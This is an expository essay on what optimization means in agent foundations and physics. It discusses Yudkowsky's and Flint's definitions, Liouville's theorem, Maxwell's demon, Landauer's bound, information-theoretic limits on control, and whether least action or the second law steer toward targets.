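# Optimization and physical law: at which level of description do processes steer toward targets?

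## What is an optimizing system, and what is a level of description?

In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are, optimization means reliably steering some part of the world into a rare outcome from many different starting points. Trees do this when they grow to full height from a seed or a stump, and so do builders and some computer programs. This definition includes narrower uses of the word, such as making a factory cheaper to run in engineering or finding the lowest value of a function in computer science. It also raises a difficulty that physics, biology and the philosophy of mind share. Everything in a tree or a builder obeys physical laws, but no term in those laws stands for a tree, a house or any other outcome.

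*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) describes a sealed chamber containing a team of builders, food, beds, lighting, a power source, building materials and a blueprint. If the chamber is left alone, it will eventually contain a house that matches the blueprint. If someone slips in at night and takes down a few walls, the builders will put them up again the next day. A billiard table with its balls still in motion obeys the same physical laws but doesn't recover from disturbances in this way. If someone moves one ball a few inches to the left, the balls will probably come to rest in a quite different arrangement than they otherwise would have, and nothing will correct the change.

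### Small targets in a large space

The house stands out partly because it is so improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) illustrates this kind of improbability with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would produce a car, or even a cart. Similarly, few of the many legal moves in chess lead to a win. On this account, an optimization process is a process that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, and both natural selection and human engineers qualify. The improbability is relative to a random draw from that space. Improbably good designs become probable once an optimization process is present, as Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) points out.

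*Measuring Optimization Power*, also by Yudkowsky (2008), turns the idea into a number. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible states from worse to better, and a measure, which fixes how much of the space any group of states takes up (with finitely many states one can simply count them). Take the state that actually came about and find the share of the space that ranks at least as high. Then:

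bits of optimization = −log₂(share of states at least as good as the outcome)

Each extra bit cuts the share in half, so that twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight possible outcomes, in which a process achieves the second-best. Two of the eight outcomes are at least that good, so the process scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth-best 1, and the worst 0. When the outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, the essay replaces the share of outcomes with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if nobody had acted. A score of 2 bits then means that this chance was one in four.

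Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) ranks the eight possible results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads is worth 3 bits. Ties lower the score, so two heads is worth only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have two heads or more. Altair also measures the change in score, so a system that climbs from the fourth-best state to the second-best gains one bit. The change is probably more useful than the score itself, because a blind draw from eight ranked outcomes scores about 1.1 bits on average by luck alone.

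The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three scores about 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. It also doesn't account for effort. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. The scores are vastly different. Yudkowsky accounts for effort separately by dividing optimization power by the resources the process used, and he calls the result intelligence. The score also depends on the choice of space. The same Corolla scores differently against all arrangements of its atoms than against all working vehicles.

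A more basic worry is that any outcome is the best possible one under some ranking, including whatever string comes up when a coin is flipped thirty times. Yudkowsky replies that stating what a process aims at, and how powerful it is, should shorten the total description of what happens, or at least improve predictions. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Nobody can do anything similar for a billiard shot, where the only way to predict the final position is to work through all the collisions. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads doesn't help either, since "it always lands heads" is already as short as a description gets. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this test depends partly on what the predictor knows. A mind able to model a human being as moving parts, for example, might have no use for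 the human's goals.

### Systems that recover

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), objects to definitions, including Yudkowsky's, on which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle's lid meets such a definition because it keeps water in the bottle far more reliably than no lid would, even though it is just a rigid object. Filan grants that Yudkowsky can exclude the lid, because it is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as something with a goal. Filan's liver is harder to exclude, because it is too complicated for a short mechanical description. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, so the definition seems to make the liver an optimizer of his bank balance. Filan suspects that a good definition would have to refer to a system's internal workings, but in a later review of the post he knew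 of no such definition.

Flint instead treats optimization as a property of a whole system. He defines an optimizing system as a closed physical system that contains both the thing doing the steering and the thing it steers. The system tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, despite disturbances on the way. A person earning money in an economy can be an optimizing system. The person's liver is a necessary part of that system, but the optimizing belongs to the system as a whole, just as an orbit involves both a planet and its star.

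His smallest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It keeps a current estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to lower (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. On each pass, the program computes the slope, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate moves to 1.004, and the program repeats the step until the slope is almost zero. Suppose someone opens a debugger halfway through and overwrites the estimate with 7. Most programs would then crash or return a wrong answer, but this one gradually lowers the estimate and prints 1.41421356, as it would have without the change.

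The basin here is smaller than Flint's description of it, which includes every number that the computer can represent. His code reaches √2 from positive starting values up to about 15.8. Started at −1, it settles on −√2; at 0, where the slope is exactly zero, it stops at once; and at 30, each step overshoots by more than the last. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, because every basin has an edge, as Flint himself stresses. He says that a system "dies" when a disturbance carries it past that edge. The basin of the builders' chamber has an edge too, since scrambling the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough would leave no builders to repair anything.

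A reviewer of the essay complained that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still reach the target. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard object in the mathematics of changing systems. This seems mathematically right, and Flint acknowledges the similarity. The clause is still useful as a reminder to look at how far the basin extends and in which directions.

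Two of the exclusions clarify the idea. A satellite that gets a small push enters a slightly different orbit and stays there, so there is no set of states to which it returns. (Later in the essay Flint lists an orbiting satellite as a limit cycle, a closed loop that draws in nearby paths. That must be a slip, since a satellite's orbit does not draw in nearby orbits.) The bottle cap is excluded because its basin and its target set both consist of the states with the water inside the bottle, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

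A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, on the other hand, does count, and many people find that too cheap. Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, from a research group in agent foundations, accepts the consequence and treats agents as the more interesting subclass. It also says plainly that the field has no accepted formal definition yet. For Flint the ball is merely a weak case. Put a robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, and the system can now cope with a barrier across the slope, which would have stopped the ball on its own. He compares optimizing systems along three dimensions:

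- Robustness is the number of directions in which one can disturb the system, and how far, before it loses its target. A self-driving car copes with being in the wrong place on the road, and much less well with changes to critical code in its memory.
- Duality is the degree to which one can separate what steers from what it steers. With a robot moving a vase the separation is easy. With a tree it fails: DNA looks like a candidate for the steering part, but every cell has its own copy, and the DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree's supply of water and energy.
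- Retargetability is the possibility of giving the system a new target by a microscopic change. A few altered memory cells will send the robot's vase to another spot. No comparable change will make the ball roll somewhere else, and to give a tree leaves of a different shape one would have to edit the genes in all its cells at once.

The word "optimizer" fits only optimizing systems with high duality, where it refers to the part that steers, such as the robot.

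Each account covers cases that the other does not. A Corolla in a car park is an extremely improbable arrangement of atoms, so it scores highly on Yudkowsky's measure. But if someone takes off a wheel, it stays off, so by Flint's standard the car alone is not an optimizing system, though the car and a mechanic together may be. The ball in the valley passes Flint's test, but Yudkowsky would presumably see no need to speak of optimization, since "things roll downhill" explains what it does.

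The two are partly connected. Suppose a system is equally likely to start anywhere in its basin and always ends in the target set, and suppose we rank the target states above all others. Any target state then scores at least log₂(size of basin ÷ size of target) bits, which is about ten bits if the basin is a thousand times larger than the target. But the bits don't measure what would have happened from a different start. A million-to-one fluke scores about twenty bits, but Flint's definition excludes it because the next attempt would end somewhere else.

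### Microstates, macrostates and levels

Flint's claim that the billiard table has no robust dimension looks too strong. Friction stops the balls however we nudge them, so "all balls at rest" is a good target set. A nudge changes only their exact final arrangement. Likewise, after the builders replace a wall, the house matches the blueprint again, but almost none of its atoms are where they would otherwise have been. Whether a system recovers depends on which differences between its states we count.

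Statistical mechanics, the part of physics that explains the behaviour of bulk matter by its molecules, has a precise vocabulary for this. A microstate is a complete specification of the system at the finest level considered. For a gas of n molecules in classical physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) explains, that takes 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. A macrostate is a class of microstates that a coarser description treats as the same, for example all those with a given volume and temperature. Coarse-graining is the rule that assigns each microstate to its macrostate. (Physicists often use the word for one particular way of doing this, which is to lay a grid over positions and momenta and ignore differences within a cell.)

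For example, if a box holds four numbered particles and a microstate specifies whether each one is in the left or right half, there are 16 microstates. A macrostate specifies only how many particles are on the left, so there are five macrostates, containing 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates. Swapping a particle on the left with one on the right changes the microstate but not the macrostate. The macrostate cannot change without the microstate changing too, because changing the number on the left requires moving a particle.

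That one-way dependence is called supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Its example is a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last microphysical detail. The copy cannot differ from the original in colour or shape, because those supervene on the arrangement of the pigment. But the copy is a forgery and the original is not, so being a forgery does not supervene on the canvas alone. It depends on the painting's history, specifically on who painted it.

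Target sets are macrostates, or collections of them. Flint insists that the states of a computer running an optimization algorithm are arrangements of its atoms, and he defines the target set as the arrangements in which certain memory cells contain the right answer. Picking out those arrangements requires a coarse-graining, in this case a rule that maps patterns of charge to numbers.

A level of description is a choice of which differences between states count. Christian List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, represents a level as a way of dividing all the possibilities into classes whose members that level's concepts cannot distinguish. One level is higher than another if its division is strictly coarser. Levels need not form a single ranking, since biology and geology may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other.

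Biologists and philosophers also use "level" to mean a rung in a hierarchy of parts and wholes, in which molecules make up cells, cells make up organisms, and organisms make up groups. These are levels of organization. A brick and a wall are related in this way, as part and whole, whereas "the atoms of the house" and "the house" can be two descriptions of one thing at one size. Among the objections that List collects is Jaegwon Kim's remark that a slab of marble is hardly a higher-level thing than the smaller pieces of marble in it. A computer has both physical and computational properties, so there is no clear answer to which level the computer itself belongs to. In *Levels*, Carl Craver (2015) argues that the metaphor has many legitimate uses with little or no connection between them, so it helps to say which one is meant each time.

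### Laws and initial conditions

Physics also splits the description of a changing system into a law and an initial condition. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is the space of possible states, and a system in state x will be in state φₜ(x) after a time t. The law fixes the function φ, and the initial condition is the state x from which the system starts. The builders' chamber and the billiard table follow the same laws and differ only in how their matter is arranged at the start.

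The line between the rule and the initial condition depends on how much the model includes. If the system is only the ball, the shape of the valley is part of the rule for how the ball moves. If the system also includes every atom of the valley, that shape is part of the initial condition, and only the basic laws remain in the rule. "The ball rolls to the centre" is then an effective rule, which holds at a higher level because of the system's present structure. A bulldozer could change this rule by reshaping the valley, without changing gravity.

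This raises three questions. The first is at which level of description optimization is visible. It is clear when we describe walls and blueprints, but it might not be in a complete list of microstates, because two different states never become one under a reversible law, the setting of *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025). The second is whether the laws of physics produce optimization by themselves or whether it all comes from special initial conditions. The third is how a system can rewrite the structure that does its steering. Yudkowsky calls what a process optimizes the object level, and the structure that does the optimizing the meta level. In the chamber, the builders' brains belong to the meta level, and they consist of atoms under the same fixed laws as the bricks.

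## Can optimization be found in a complete microscopic description?

The argument against finding optimization in a complete microscopic description rests on reversibility. Steering brings many different starting states to a few final ones. The basic laws of physics are reversible, leaving aside the disputed case of quantum measurement, so they take different states to different states. If we describe every particle in a closed system, the number of possible states therefore never shrinks. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, concludes that goal-directed behaviour is absent from the complete description and appears only when we follow part of the system or describe the whole less precisely. This conclusion is largely right, but the argument needs a premise stronger than reversibility, and "absent" has to be read in a weaker sense.

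### States that never merge

If a system has finitely many possible states, counting them is enough to show that, under a reversible law, a target set cannot be smaller than the basin of starting states that lead into it. Suppose that 1,000 starting states all lead into the target set within an hour. A reversible law takes them to 1,000 different states, so the target set must contain at least 1,000 states.

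Positions and velocities vary continuously, and there reversibility alone proves too little. A rule that halves every number sends different numbers to different numbers, and doubling undoes it, yet it squeezes everything toward zero. What rules out such squeezing in mechanics is Liouville's theorem. It concerns the space whose axes are the positions and momenta of all the particles, so that each point is one microstate. Let A be any set of microstates and μ(A) its volume in that space. For a closed system that obeys Hamilton's equations, the standard form of the laws of classical mechanics,

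μ(φₜ(A)) = μ(A) for every time t.

The set may stretch into fine threads, but its volume stays the same, like that of an incompressible fluid. If E is the energy, a position q changes at the rate ∂E/∂p and its momentum p at the rate −∂E/∂q. The spreading along q is then ∂²E/∂q∂p and the spreading along p is −∂²E/∂p∂q, so the two cancel and the volume doesn't change. If every state in a basin B has reached the target set T by time t, the target must therefore be at least as large as the basin: μ(B) = μ(φₜ(B)) ≤ μ(T).

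Samengo states the argument in terms of entropy. If the state x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state. A thousand equally likely states have an entropy of about 10 bits. Steering lowers the entropy, because the final state is easier to guess than the initial one. But Touchette and Lloyd point out in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that the entropy of a complete description stays constant when the evolution preserves volume.

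Samengo's own version of the argument is that a fully specified state has zero entropy and keeps it forever. This is weaker than it looks, because the entropy of a single known state would stay at zero even under a deterministic law that merged states. The argument needs a spread of possible starting states, since merging those would lower the entropy.

The argument also does not show that a complete description leaves anything out. Anyone with a list of every particle's position at every moment could check whether a house stood in the builders' chamber on Friday, because the house supervenes on the particles. A thousand such lists, each from a different starting state, would contain a thousand houses. They would show convergence only once someone grouped the final microstates together as "house", because those microstates differ from one another just as the initial ones did.

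### A controller made of two bits

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, analyse a controller small enough to write out in full. One bit is the object, whose value x nobody knows. The other is the controller's memory, which starts at 0. The controller copies x into the memory and then flips the object if the memory contains 1. With the object written first:

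(x, 0) → (x, x) → (0, x)

The object ends at 0 whatever it was before, and the memory holds the object's old value. To see that the joint map is one-to-one, we also need the cases where the memory does not start blank. "Copying" then means flipping the memory if the object is 1.

| Start (object, memory) | After copying | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
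| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The four starting states lead to four different final states. The table also shows that the object's order comes from the memory, since the object always ends with the memory's initial value. If the memory starts at 1, the same device steers the object to 1, which is a small example of Flint's retargetability. The controller only moves certainty from the memory to the object, so if nobody knows the memory's initial value, nobody will know the object's final value either.

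The device has also used up its blank bit. If someone scrambles the object and runs the device again, the object will end at x, the old unknown value. To return the object to 0 after each of n disturbances, the device needs n blank bits, and only one of the 2ⁿ possible states of an n-bit memory is entirely blank.

The same constraint applies to the program that computes the square root of two. Information about whether it started from 1 or 7 must move from the memory cell to somewhere else in the computer or its surroundings. According to Samengo, Edward Fredkin showed how a machine that loses no information can still compute functions that discard it, such as AND, where a result of 0 doesn't determine the inputs. The machine needs extra variables that start in a known state. During the computation, these fill with "garbage" values that preserve the information missing from the output.

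### Maxwell's demon and the cost of a blank memory

James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century demon is a larger version of this device. In Samengo's telling, a gas fills two chambers separated by a wall with a small sliding door. The demon opens the door to molecules coming from the right and closes it to those from the left. Eventually all the gas is in the left chamber, wherever the molecules started. Someone who looked only at the gas could say that it tends to shrink, and would predict its behavior rather well. But the demon's memory now records where the molecules were, and the total entropy of the gas and demon has not changed.

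The demon seemed to threaten the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system does not fall. It could let the compressed gas push a piston, then start again. Charles Bennett answered that the demon can, in principle, measure and record without expending energy as long as it has blank memory. When the memory is full, the demon has to clear it. Clearing is also steering, because it takes both 0 and 1 to 0. A reversible law allows this only if the difference between the two starting states moves elsewhere, and it moves into the surroundings as heat.

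Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961 that clearing a bit costs at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. (Samengo gives the cost as kT, without the factor ln 2.) At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

For one mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules, the demon has to record at least one bit per molecule. Clearing that memory takes at least 1,700 joules. A piston needs the same minimum work to compress the gas to half its volume at constant temperature, so using the demon saves no work.

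Experiments support the bound. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory out of a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells. As they lengthened the erasure, the average heat levelled off at Landauer's value. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) also confirms the bound. Physicists still disagree about which step of the demon's cycle produces the compensating entropy, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes it to measurement. The dispute makes little difference here, because on either account the gas loses entropy only if something else gains at least as much.

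Living cells have to clear their memories too. When a cell copies its DNA, Samengo explains, the starting position of each loose building block affects the shape of the enzymes that put it in place, and the cell must restore those enzymes before they can repeat the step. It does so by taking in glucose and oxygen and giving off heat, carbon dioxide and water, whose molecules can be arranged in many more ways than those it took in. Samengo infers that anything that repeatedly reaches a goal needs a metabolism in this broad sense, whether or not it is alive.

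### How much steering a bit of observation buys

Touchette and Lloyd turned this accounting into a limit on controllers. An open-loop controller acts in the same way whatever state the system is in, as a hand brake does. A closed-loop controller observes the system first. Let X be the state of the system and C the state of the controller. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that one of them reveals about the other. Then

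ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C),

where ΔH(closed) is the entropy that the closed-loop controller removes and ΔH(open) is the most that open-loop control could remove. Each bit of observation buys at most one extra bit of narrowing.

The two-bit controller reaches this limit. It can only leave the object alone or flip it, and neither action reduces the object's entropy, so ΔH(open) = 0. A perfect copy of a random bit supplies one bit of information, and the controller removes one bit of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd also consider imperfect copies. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, the object ends at 0 nine times in ten. That leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has removed 0.53. If the copy is wrong half the time, the controller removes no entropy. If it is always wrong, the controller removes one bit, as it does with a perfect copy, but the object always ends at 1 instead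 of 0.

In the longer of their two papers, Touchette and Lloyd define the open-loop term as the most entropy that any available action could remove from any starting distribution, because a controller that has made an observation faces a different distribution from the original one. Their limit covers only one round of observing and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) reports that some strategies can exceed the total obtained by simply adding up the information from many rounds, because that sum ignores correlations with earlier measurements. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports an analogous result for repeated rounds, in terms of physical entropy.

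Some systems need a steady supply of information just to stay where they are. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 by rx(1 − x). With r = 3.7825, x changes chaotically, and small differences grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. x stays at 0.7355 forever, but only if it equals that value exactly. A controller that observed x and made small adjustments to r kept it close to this point for 100 steps. When they switched the controller off, x soon moved away. To keep x within a given interval, the controller has to measure it to within about two-thirds of the interval's width, which takes at least 0.59 bits per step.

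### The ball without friction

Friction makes a ball settle at the bottom of a valley, although *The ground of optimization* never mentions it. The ball looks like a counterexample to all this because it settles without observing or recording anything. Without friction, a ball released one metre above the bottom would pass the lowest point at full speed, climb a metre up the other side and come back, repeatedly. If the valley is a parabola, then in suitable units each state of the ball moves in a circle in the plane of position and momentum. A patch of possible starting states rotates and keeps its area, as Liouville's theorem requires. Similarly, a satellite doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, because there is almost nothing in space to take energy away from it.

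If we add a friction force of −γp, the two rates of spreading no longer cancel, and the area of the patch shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt). The ball settles, but we are no longer completely describing a closed system. The friction term stands in for an enormous number of atoms in the ball, the ground and the air. Those atoms absorb the energy, and their motion preserves the differences between one starting point and another.

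A one-kilogram ball that starts a metre up gives off about 10 joules, which at 300 K raises the entropy of its surroundings by about 3 × 10²¹ bits. Narrowing the ball's position and momentum along one direction to one part in ten thousand each removes only about 27 bits of entropy from the ball. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the ball is under open-loop control, and they note that a controller needs no information when it can use dissipative dynamics.

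### When a coarse description has a rule of its own

Steering can also appear in a closed system as a whole if we group its microstates into macrostates. But a grouping doesn't automatically come with a rule for what happens next. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, gives the condition. Let T be the map that takes each microstate s to its successor one step later, and let c(s) be the macrostate that contains s. The macrostates have a dynamics of their own if there is a map M such that

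c(T(s)) = M(c(s)) for every microstate s.

Butterfield says that two levels "mesh" when coarse-graining a state and then evolving it gives the same result as evolving it and then coarse-graining. If two microstates in the same macrostate evolve into different macrostates, the levels don't mesh, and the coarse description is indeterministic even though the fine one is deterministic.

The two-bit controller fails this test if we describe only the object. An object at 0 stays at 0 when the memory is blank and changes to 1 when it isn't. "The object goes to 0" is a rule only if we limit the description to blank memories, and even then it holds for just one step.

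Many useful rules in physics have similar restrictions. Butterfield's examples include the diffusion equation and the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids. He allows that such a rule may hold only for a limited time or fail for a small class of microstates. The coarse-graining may also be more complicated than a division into classes, and the derivation may need an idealization, such as infinitely many particles.

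When meshing fails, one can try to redraw the macrostates, but merging them may make them too large to be informative, and splitting them may produce new ones that break up at the next step. Failure can also be harmless, as in pilot-wave theory, a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. There, a deterministic lower-level law produces the standard quantum probabilities at the higher level.

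Butterfield treats a goal as an attractor among macrostates. Following the physicist George Ellis's account of feedback control, he calls a map "conforming" if it sends every macrostate to a single desired one. In another model, each system's goal depends on its own history and its environment's. The systems change state at random, but a system that enters its goal stays there. He doesn't require the microscopic map T to be reversible, and he allows for open systems.

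In a closed system with finitely many microstates and a reversible law, a goal of this kind is impossible. At each step, as many microstates leave any macrostate as enter it, so a macrostate that no microstate ever leaves cannot be entered from outside.

A large macrostate can still come very close to being an attractor. In the earlier example of numbered particles in a box, an even split between left and right covers 6 microstates when there are four particles. If the one microstate with every particle on the left moves into this group, another has to move out, so one in six leaves. With 100 particles, the even split covers about 10²⁹ microstates, and one leaving is too small a fraction to notice.

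The same is true of the builders' house, which is a small target if we count arrangements of bricks. But if nearly every start leads to a house, the macrostate "house finished, food eaten, power source run down, air warmer" must contain at least about as many microstates as all those starts together, and in practice it contains enormously more.

### Does freezing water have a goal?

Samengo also argues in the other direction, that whenever the entropy of a system falls, we can ascribe a goal to it, namely the narrow range of states in which it ends. But a car that has driven once from one place to another need not be self-driving, so Samengo adds that we have to vary the starting point and the traffic before we can speak of a goal.

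Water in a freezer passes this test. Its molecules can start in any of a vast number of arrangements, and they end up in a crystal lattice. Freezing lowers the entropy of a mole of water by about 22 joules per kelvin, or nearly 4 bits per molecule, and the freezer carries the heat away. If someone melts a corner of the ice, it freezes again. It seems far more plausible that falling entropy is too weak a test for having a goal than that water has the goal of becoming ice. Samengo partly anticipates this objection by noting that observers do not see a purpose in every fall of entropy.

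One could strengthen the test by requiring the narrowing to depend on observation. This would exclude the ice, because the freezer draws out heat in the same way however the molecules are arranged. It would also exclude the ball in the valley and keep the demon. But it would keep the two-bit controller too, which hardly seems to have more purpose than an ice tray. Touchette and Lloyd claim less than Samengo does. They treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control, but not sufficient.

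Goals don't always involve a fall in entropy either. A croupier who shuffles a new deck deliberately steers it toward disorder. Once the controller of the logistic map has brought the value close to 0.7355, it only keeps the entropy from rising. So the one-to-one correspondence that Samengo claims between goals and falling entropy fails in both directions. Even without that correspondence, whenever part of a closed system narrows to a smaller range of states, the differences between its starting states still have to go elsewhere in the system.

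### Does an optimizing system have to be closed?

If we describe Flint's closed systems atom by atom and measure the size of a set by its volume, Liouville's theorem implies that the target is no smaller than the basin. None of his examples then counts as optimization, for the same reason that he excluded the bottle cap.

Flint discusses a related worry, that anything in a sealed chamber eventually runs down as its power source gives out and its materials decay, leaving only a uniform gas. He suggests either supplying power from outside or requiring the system to approach its target only up to some time T. The time limit deals with the decay, but it doesn't help with Liouville's theorem, which holds at every moment. Outside power does help with the theorem if the system can also get rid of its waste, because the system is then open.

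Flint's example of a tree shows how easy this is to forget. He places the tree in a sealed cube, 100 metres on a side, with fertile soil and a suitable atmosphere. If the cube really is sealed, no sunlight gets in, and the tree will die.

A better repair is to use the essay's opening statement of the definition, in which the configuration of "some part of the universe" moves toward the target. On this reading, the whole system can be closed, and only a part of it, or a coarse description of it, has to narrow. The builders, the square-root program and the ball with friction then all qualify again.

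Flint wanted closed systems so that nobody would study an inert object while something outside it did the steering, and this is still a good reason to draw the boundary widely. But "small" in "small target set" has to refer to size within a chosen part or coarse-graining of the system, not to the volume of microstates in the whole system, and the definition should specify which part or coarse-graining is meant.

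## Do the laws of physics by themselves steer toward targets?

Optimizing systems obey the same physical laws as everything else, but what a tree or a team of builders ends up producing depends on how their matter is arranged. Some laws are easy to read as steering toward targets. Textbooks often present mechanics as a law under which bodies move so as to minimize a quantity called the action. Under the second law of thermodynamics, closed systems move toward one kind of final state, and several scientists have proposed further laws under which matter tends to organize itself. None of these gives a closed system a small target, though the laws do make parts of a system settle into orderly states such as crystals.

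### Least action

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it at the same height one second later. Newton's second law gives its path step by step, because the force at each moment fixes the acceleration. Hamilton's principle, often called the principle of least action, gives the same path in a different way. It compares all the imaginable paths that start and end at the same places and times as the real one. For each path, we take the kinetic energy T minus the potential energy V at every moment and add up the results:

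S = ∫ (T − V) dt.

S is the action. The real ball rises about 1.2 metres, and its action is about −4 joule-seconds if we measure V from the height of the hand. A ball that rose half as high in the same second would have an action of −3, and one that rose twice as high would have an action of 0.

This looks like steering, since the ball seems to pick the best route to a place it hasn't reached yet. Some early advocates of the principle, such as Pierre Louis Maupertuis, saw it as a sign of nature's economy and even based a proof of God's existence on it, according to *Between Laws and Models*, a philosophical study of this branch of mechanics. The dispute about purpose has never quite ended, and *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) counts the principle among the most philosophically conflicting laws in physics.

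Working out what the principle requires at each moment removes most of the mystery. Let x(t) be the real path, and change it slightly to x(t) + η(t), where η is zero at both ends. To first order, the action of a particle of mass m changes by

δS = ∫ (mẋη̇ − V′(x)η) dt = −∫ (mẍ + V′(x)) η dt.

Dots stand for rates of change and V′ for the slope of the potential energy. The second form follows from integration by parts. Under Hamilton's principle, this change is zero for every η, including one that differs from zero only for an instant, so mẍ = −V′(x) must hold at every moment. This is Newton's law. The acceleration depends on the force at the ball's present position, so anyone who knows the ball's position and velocity now can calculate the rest of its path without knowing where it will land.

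The derivation also requires only that the action be stationary, not that it be a minimum, as the name "least action" suggests. Stationary means that the first-order change is zero, as it is for height at a valley floor, a summit or a mountain pass. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, show that the action is a minimum for short enough paths. For long enough paths in most force fields that don't change with time, it is a saddle point, lower than on some neighbouring paths and higher than on others. It is never a maximum, although Lagrange wrote that it could be. They compare this to routes on a globe. The arc of a great circle from the north pole is the shortest route until it passes the south pole. Beyond that, it is still as straight as a route on a globe can be, but a shorter route goes round the other side.

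A mass on a spring passes from one case to the other after half a period. Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, gives a short proof. For a spring, the action of a changed path is the action of the real path plus the action of the change η by itself, so we only need to know whether S[η] is positive. Let the path last for a time τ, let the period be 2π/ω, and let η be a wave of n arches, κ sin(nπt/τ). Then

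S[η] = (mκ²τ/4)(n²π²/τ² − ω²).

With one arch, this is positive only if τ is less than π/ω, half a period. If the period is two seconds, every change to a half-second path raises the action. On a path of one and a half seconds, a change with one arch lowers the action and a change with two arches raises it. But the mass follows the same equation of motion in both cases, so the motion cannot result from minimizing the action.

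When the two end points are exactly half a period (one second) apart, they don't determine the path. A mass that leaves the centre at any speed is back at the centre one second later, so infinitely many real motions join the same two end points. No real motion takes it from the centre to anywhere else in that time.

The same motion can also make more than one quantity stationary. *Between Laws and Models* gives the example of a particle of unit mass that oscillates in two dimensions with the same frequency in each. The quantity added up over time to get the action is usually ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) − ½ω²(x² + y²), but ẋẏ − ω²xy gives the same equations of motion. With the second formula, some changes to the path lower the action, however short the path is. Whether the particle's path minimizes the action therefore depends on which formula we use.

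Even if the action were always a minimum, this would not be optimization in the sense of a large basin and a small target. The paths compared in the principle are imaginary alternatives between two fixed points, whereas a basin contains many real starting states. If someone knocks the ball sideways in mid-flight, it lands somewhere else. Its new path also has stationary action, but only compared with other paths to the new landing place. *The Principle of Least Action as Interpreted by Nature and by the Observer* (Gondran and Gondran, 2012) draws a similar distinction. It treats the action with a fixed end point as a tool an observer uses to reconstruct a path afterwards, and shows that another form of the action, calculated forward from initial conditions, needs no final causes.

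The standard principle also leaves out the friction that makes the ball settle in the valley, because it assumes that the forces keeping a body on a surface do no work.

### The second law

The second law of thermodynamics seems a better candidate, because a closed system moves toward maximum entropy from almost any starting state, and does so again after a disturbance. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint argues that this makes the universe at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because the target is nearly as large as the basin of states that lead to it. Almost every possible arrangement of the universe's matter is close to a uniform gas, and only the rare arrangements that contain things like stars and galaxies fall outside the target.

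If the box from the earlier example holds 10,000 particles, more than 99.99% of its microstates have between 4,800 and 5,200 of them on the left. Reaching that range is therefore about a ten-thousandth of a bit of optimization on Yudkowsky's measure. If all the particles start on the left, they spread from a tiny set of states into a huge one, which is the reverse of steering.

For part of a system, however, the second law can produce a small target. A part that exchanges heat with surroundings at a constant temperature and pressure tends to lower its free energy, which is its energy (plus a small term for its volume) minus the temperature times its entropy. At low temperatures the energy matters more, so an orderly arrangement with low energy can have the lowest free energy. This is why water freezes below 0 °C. Salt crystals and snowflakes form in much the same way, without anyone designing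 or assembling them.

The view that the laws favour organization is therefore partly right, but the laws do not guarantee that there is anything colder to absorb the water's heat. A universe that started at maximum entropy would have the same laws but no colder place for heat to go. Physicists trace the supply of low entropy to the state of the early universe, which is an initial condition.

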